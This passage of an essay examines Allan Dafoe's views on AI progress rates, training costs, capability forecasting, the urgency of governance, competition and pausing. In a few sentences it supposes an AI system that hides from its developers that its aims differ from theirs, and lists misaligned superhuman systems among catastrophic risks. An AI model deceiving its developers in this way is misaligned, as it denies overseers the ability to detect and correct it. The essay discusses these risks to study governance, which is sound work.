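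Genewein and colleagues see three routes to recursive improvement. AI can design better algorithms and chips, produce data that trains its successors, or work in groups whose specialisation frees resources for further growth. In the extreme case growth would be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as capabilities grow. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, there would be infinitely many doublings within two years. No physical system can do that, and they expect growth to level off, but they don't know when.

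Experiments take time, chip factories take longer to build, and research tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that if AI could do the researchers' work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many in little more than a year, at the same cost. They admit that this is slightly generous because the tenfold figure includes extra spending on hardware. Without that spending, effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take nearly two years. That is still far quicker than training people, but extra researchers would not make a slow experiment finish sooner.

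### Training costs and usage prices

In the interview, Dafoe cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. He concluded that a model costing $100 million to train would cost $10 million two years later and $1 million two years after that, rounding a ninefold drop every two years to tenfold. He counted only better algorithms, and cheaper hardware reduces the cost further. Genewein and colleagues also report estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves up to sixfold a year.

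| What improves | Fall in cost per year | Cost of a $100 million training run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, at Dafoe's rate | 3-fold | $11.1 million |
| Algorithms at that rate, and hardware | 4.5-fold | $4.9 million |
| Algorithms at the higher rate, and hardware | 9-fold | $1.2 million |

These figures are for reaching the *same* capability again. The largest training runs are becoming more expensive, because each year their computing power quadruples while hardware becomes only 1.5 times as cost-effective. At those rates, a company that spent $100 million on a record-sized run would need about $700 million for another record-sized run two years later.

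The price of using a model has fallen faster. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar would cost about 0.6 cents two years later. The price reflects competition and more efficient ways of serving customers, as well as better hardware and algorithms. For the underlying cost of computation, Genewein and colleagues use a more cautious estimate, a fourfold fall each year. Even at that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

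Falling prices could therefore bring large changes even if the best models stopped improving, which is close to the general-purpose technology perspective in Dafoe's 2020 essay. Genewein and colleagues see two reasons these changes might not happen. Useful work may increasingly require larger, more expensive models, and both sides in contests such as cyber-defence may keep paying for the best models.

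### Forecasting particular capabilities

Dafoe has long wanted forecasts of specific capabilities that people can check. In an appendix to his 2018 agenda, he gave six criteria for choosing what to forecast:

- The target should be relevant, for example a sign of an important economic, military or technical achievement.
- It should be accurate. If E is the important event and Y is reaching the target, Y should almost always happen when E does, and almost never when E does not.
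- It should be specified clearly enough that nobody argues later about whether it happened.
- Its near-term probability should be as close to 50% as possible, because forecasters learn little when an event they considered almost impossible fails to occur.
- Success at forecasting it should indicate skill at longer-range forecasts.
- The targets should be informative as a set, so that one does not simply follow from another.

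He later helped apply such forecasting in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues. They tested Google's Gemini 1.0 models, and professional forecasters from the Swift Centre predicted when future models would reach certain scores on the same tests. Dafoe did not give the predicted dates in the interview. He called the forecasts thoughtful, reasonable and better than a judgement without numbers, but said the field still had to learn how well the method worked. He was also hopeful about "observational scaling laws", which use results from existing model families to predict how later ones will do on complex tasks.

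In his best-known short-range prediction, Dafoe said he could imagine "quite significant capabilities in cyber" within six, 12 or 18 months. Gemini had scored between 1 and 2 for cybersecurity on what he called a "very subjective" five-point scale, but he suspected that such tests could understate a model's abilities. In Project Naptime, Google researchers had found that models did much better at cyber tasks when they had tools, an interactive environment and room to reason.

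The conversation seems to date from October or November 2024, because Dafoe mentioned the 2024 Nobel Prizes and meetings due in November. His period would then have run from about spring 2025 to spring 2026. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control over it. This is surely a significant capability, and it appeared around the end of his period or soon after.

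It is harder to say whether he got the timing right, because he said "I can imagine" without giving a probability and didn't define "quite significant". The prediction therefore fails his own 2018 criterion of being clearly specified. He could have met it by giving, say, a 50% chance that an AI system would find a hundred new flaws in the Linux kernel without human help by May 2026.

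## Why he thinks governance is urgent, and whether the pace can be changed

Dafoe's case for preparing now does not depend on AI arriving soon. It needs only a modest chance of that, along with four other claims. Dafoe made most of the argument in the introduction to his 2018 agenda, though he did not set it out as a list:

1. There is a real chance that AI will transform the world soon. He used the survey's odds of about 10% within ten years.
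2. The stakes are extreme. He named four catastrophic risks: totalitarian rule that AI makes hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims differ from ours, and competition that wears away whatever people value.
3. Good institutions would greatly reduce these risks, but they take years to build.
4. Few people are working on the problem, partly because most of the benefits would go to other countries and later generations.
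5. The change may come with little warning.

Dafoe thought the right institutions were "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. He was less explicit about how long they take to build, but in his 2022 chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* he called strong global institutions for powerful AI a challenge without historical parallel. In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he also described a discouraging precedent, the 1940s plans for international control of nuclear weapons. The plans came close to strong global governance but failed, he thought, largely because of Stalin.

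A scenario in the agenda shows why the delay matters. In it, a laboratory expects superhuman strategic capabilities within 6 to 24 months, possibly including lie detection, cyber-operations, persuasion and AI research. Dafoe wrote that even with this notice, nobody would know which capabilities would come first, how they would combine, or how hard it would be to build them safely. Governments would have to rely mostly on the laws, agreements and expertise they already had.

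### What a 10% chance implies

Suppose the 10% chance is spread evenly over ten years and adequate preparation takes eight years. The agenda's figure for twenty years was 25%, which leaves an average of 1.5% a year for the second decade.

| Preparation starts | Preparation is complete | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| now | year 8 | 8% |
| in 2 years | year 10 | 10% |
| in 5 years | year 13 | 14.5% |
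| in 10 years | year 18 | 22% |

Waiting ten years nearly triples the chance of being unprepared. It is worse to wait for a laboratory's warning, because even 24 months' notice would leave preparations six years short.

Some of the table's figures are less helpful to Dafoe's case. Starting an eight-year programme now rather than in ten years makes a difference only if AI arrives between year 8 and year 18. The chance of that is 14%, and 12 of those 14 percentage points fall in the second decade. The 10% chance that AI arrives within ten years is more alarming, but an eight-year programme would finish too late for most of it.

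Whether 14 percentage points justify the effort depends on the stakes and on how well preparation works. If an unprepared world has a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, and preparation halves that risk, starting now lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.4 percentage points. That is a large reduction if the catastrophe is a nuclear war. If the institutions would not have helped, the gain is zero.

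Dafoe gave a simpler version of this argument to people who expect transformative AI only after many decades. He told Wiblin and Harris that governments should have a portfolio of policies against different risks, and that a large risk deserves some effort unless one can confidently rule it out. In *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides from about 2017, he warned against being too sure that something will happen, being too sure that it won't, and deciding that a possibility isn't worth studying because it is uncertain.

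In a 2019 talk, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe illustrated this with a disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that in 1939 Fermi dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction as "Nuts!" and then explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%, which happens to be the survey's figure too. Dafoe quoted Szilard's recollection that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing the possibility down and Szilard took to mean assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. Dafoe called Fermi's attitude scientific conservatism and Szilard's policy conservatism. A scientist tries not to assert what the evidence hasn't yet established, while a policymaker tries not to be caught unprepared by something it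 hasn't yet ruled out.

Szilard looks wise in this example because the chain reaction did work, and people forget the dangers with a 10% chance that came to nothing. Acting early on a frightening possibility can prevent a disaster, but it can also start a race. Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, so his precautions included drafting the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that helped to start the American bomb project.

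### The exchange with Oren Etzioni

Dafoe defended part of this reasoning two years before the agenda. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. He had asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

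Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the fellows had given a date but had not been asked about danger. Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They pointed to Nick Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers, in which over half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity. They also recalled that in 1933 Lord Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine" less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Etzioni apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left the rest of the dispute for time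 to settle.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant danger can still be a danger, but this doesn't show that work must begin at once. If superintelligence were certain to be 50 years away and preparation took eight, the world could wait 42 years to start. Etzioni held something like this view. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over 50 to 100 years, but not urgent. In a later article he proposed watching for signs that AGI was close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's notes on that article, lists fully self-driving cars and AI doctors among the signs.

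So the two sides differ mainly over whether warnings will come early enough. Dafoe had once relied on the weakness of machines at Go as a sign, but in 2016 it failed to give him any advance warning. Etzioni's signs have partly appeared too. In the interview published in 2025, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours about riding in a driverless Waymo taxi. Someone who had waited for that sign would now have good reason to start preparing, but would still need just as long to prepare.

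### What shorter timelines change

Shorter timelines directly strengthen only the first premise, that transformation may come soon. The stakes are the same whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2060, and faster progress does not necessarily eliminate advance warning. The claim that the problem is neglected has weakened as AI has improved. In 2018 Dafoe's centre had about a dozen people, and he called scholarly attention negligible. By the later interview he was discussing government safety institutes in Britain and the United States and a European code of practice, though he still saw a huge gap in social science.

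They also change which remedies make sense, because beyond some point a higher chance of early arrival makes slow preparation less useful. Suppose the chance of transformation is 10 percentage points a year for the next five years. An eight-year programme starting today would have at least a 50% chance of finishing too late, compared with 20% for a two-year programme.

Building a research field is the clearest case. In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the study of AI strategy was about two years behind technical AI safety and that researchers were still working out its most important questions. He encouraged newcomers to read widely, find a problem that suited them, and look for sympathetic professors to supervise them. "We don't know how quickly we need it", he said of this new social science, but "we should not dawdle". His colleague Shane Legg still gives a 50% chance of "minimal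 AGI" by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays an interview with the *Financial Times*. A student who began a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026 would finish in 2030, two years after that date.

In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe proposed a partial solution called "scalable governance". He urged researchers to work on present problems in ways that will also help with later, more extreme ones. For example, a system for auditing today's models is useful now and also trains the people who would have to inspect more dangerous systems.

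### Competition and the Japanese case

Dafoe's earliest academic work was about how far people can choose things like when a technology arrives. Scholars who rejected technological determinism liked to say that technology opens a door but forces nobody through it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology while nobody else gains from it. Once one group does gain, the others must adopt it or gradually lose their resources to that group.

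His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years. They kept most of the outside world away and restored the samurai to the top of society. By Dafoe's account, they also gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, handed over white flags for the Japanese to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration and a government determined to learn all it could about Western industry.

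Japan's choice lasted some two centuries, until a stronger power overrode it. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that it lasted that long because Japan is an island and was hard to invade. A company that stopped developing frontier models today would have no such protection, since its rivals could pass it within months.

Dafoe does not think structure explains everything. He observed that historians who study events close up tend to find human choices, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose, and he thinks both are seeing something real. This matters for AI because current disputes are about months and years. A theory that explains why every great power eventually industrialised cannot show whether a dangerous model must appear in 2027 or could be delayed until 2029.

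Critics of what they call the AGI ideology argue that describing AGI as inevitable is itself harmful. They say that if everyone speaks as though AGI is coming and will have certain properties, citizens lose the chance to imagine AI differently, and companies can excuse their decisions by saying that someone else would have made them. Dafoe replied that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible. Otherwise they will spend their effort on changes that the system cancels out, when they could have worked on something that lasts.

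This advice is sensible, but Dafoe concedes more to the critics in his own work. In 2018 he warned Wiblin and Harris that merely believing in an arms race can help cause one. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin was apparently improvising as he spoke to students about their science projects, but news media carried the remark around the world. If so, predicting that nobody can stop AGI may also help make it unstoppable.

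In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast from the same year, Dafoe said that investment in AI research "will not stop, certainly globally". He also said that if competitors perceived a prize, development would probably go faster than was best for everyone, including them. These statements are consistent if the pace is a coordination problem, which no company or country can fix alone, though all of them might gain from an agreement.

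### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Some people who accept that AI will arrive hope to influence which technologies arrive before it. The idea, known as differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Dafoe's favourite example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Other examples are a vaccine developed before an outbreak and cheap solar power that replaces fossil fuels before an economy depends on them.

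He has serious doubts about how often this can work. Someone has to find two technically viable paths at a moment when a little extra effort would determine which one is taken. But anyone who can spot even one viable next step could build a business on it, so others are probably pursuing it already. Whoever finds the two paths must then foresee the consequences of each, including the later technologies it leads to, and people are bad at predicting even the direct effects of an invention.

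The market may also cancel out the effort. Researchers motivated by AGI safety developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it turned out to be essential for making chatbots useful. Dafoe suggested that without those researchers, companies might still have solved the problem perhaps two years later, because an assistant that doesn't follow instructions doesn't sell. On that estimate, the early work brought a safety technique forward by two years, and may also have brought forward the products that needed it.

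Even so, he considers safety and alignment "very good bets". He concludes that researchers should look for problems that the market will not solve in time, and gives deception as an example. Today's products give companies little reason to prepare for an AI system that can hide that its aims differ from its developers', yet the problem might first become serious just when the systems become dangerous. Two years would be a large gain on this problem, given how little warning his 2018 scenario allowed.

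### What he recommends at Google DeepMind

Dafoe's practical proposals assume that frontier development will continue. His team helped produce Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which requires the company to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. At the time of the interview, the framework was only six pages long and left the detailed commitments for the following year.

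Wiblin objected that such a system fails if the tests miss something. Dafoe agreed that this was a weakness, and said the main protection was staged release. Google first uses a model internally, then gives it to a growing group of trusted testers, and later opens it to everyone. It doesn't publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because it couldn't take them back. This lets it add monitoring or change the model if someone discovers a dangerous ability.

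He also wants companies to converge on common standards, because separate frameworks would serve neither them nor the public. Speaking for Google, he said governments and outside evaluators must have a role too.

But careful companies cannot stop others from reaching the same capabilities later, when training costs have fallen. Dafoe answers that "two years is a long time". The best models, in responsible hands, could defend against misuse of models that are two years older, which he called "the win condition". This might work well in cybersecurity, where defenders can find a flaw and patch it. He was more worried about biology, since a single engineered disease could do great damage before a vaccine reached most people. The two-year lead is also not guaranteed, because it comes from his estimate of how fast training gets cheaper. A rival who has a large budget or downloads published weights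 would not have to wait for costs to fall.

### Pausing, slowing or carrying on

The plan gives Dafoe a reason to oppose a pause by only the most careful companies, because such a pause would shrink the lead that defenders rely on. He has never treated slowness as a goal in itself. A 2018 policy paper he wrote with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn includes both safety and "expeditious progress" among its aims.

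Supporters of a pause have an objection that this reasoning does not answer. Wiblin told Dafoe that they are angry that companies expose everyone to a possible disaster without anything like adequate consent, and that many want legislatures to explicitly approve the work before it goes ahead. Dafoe took the concern seriously but denied that companies were proceeding without any democratic involvement, mentioning citizen juries, a free press, regulators and safety institutes. But these are mostly ways for the public to be heard, and they don't meet the campaigners' demand for the power to refuse.

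Dafoe's own premises leave room for a coordinated slowdown. He told 80,000 Hours that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could limit its use of AI to what was safe, even with alignment only 90% solved. His early slides also include the view that safety is "not a hard problem if we have two years once we have the system", and almost impossible without those two years. He presented this as one opinion among several. If it is right, being able to stop for two years once the system exists would be more useful than a slightly slower pace now.

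Others think the hurry is misplaced. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and risky uses require caution. They would rather make society resilient than try to control a supposed superintelligence. Dafoe agrees that adopting AI is often slow and expensive, but several of the dangers he worries about don't depend on the whole economy adopting it. One hostile group with a capable hacking system might be enough to cause serious harm, and his theory of competition predicts that armed forces will hurry to adopt AI when they fear falling behind.

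Dafoe believed that competition makes AI hard to stop before he worked at Google, though the belief is convenient for an employee of one of the competitors. He used the Japanese case in his master's thesis, and in 2018, three years before he joined DeepMind, he told the Future of Life Institute that research would not stop. He also praised Google's parent company as a good corporate citizen in that conversation. The conflict of interest is more troubling for his recommendations, which leave companies to judge the dangers of their own products until outside institutions catch up. When Wiblin complained that AI companies say they want binding rules but never back a specific law that would cost them much, Dafoe pointed to Google's voluntary commitments and its help with the European code of practice, neither of which is an example of backing such a law.

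Dafoe's colleague Legg has since shown some interest in slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, proposed releasing frontier models more slowly for safety, without halting research completely. According to 凤凰网, Legg called the idea worth considering but said that people still had to discuss how it would work. He also said that capabilities must not get ahead of safety measures. This is Legg's view and does not commit Dafoe or Google. Slower releases would give testers and governments more time with each model before the public gets it, but they would not necessarily slow research, because companies could keep using unreleased models to build better ones.
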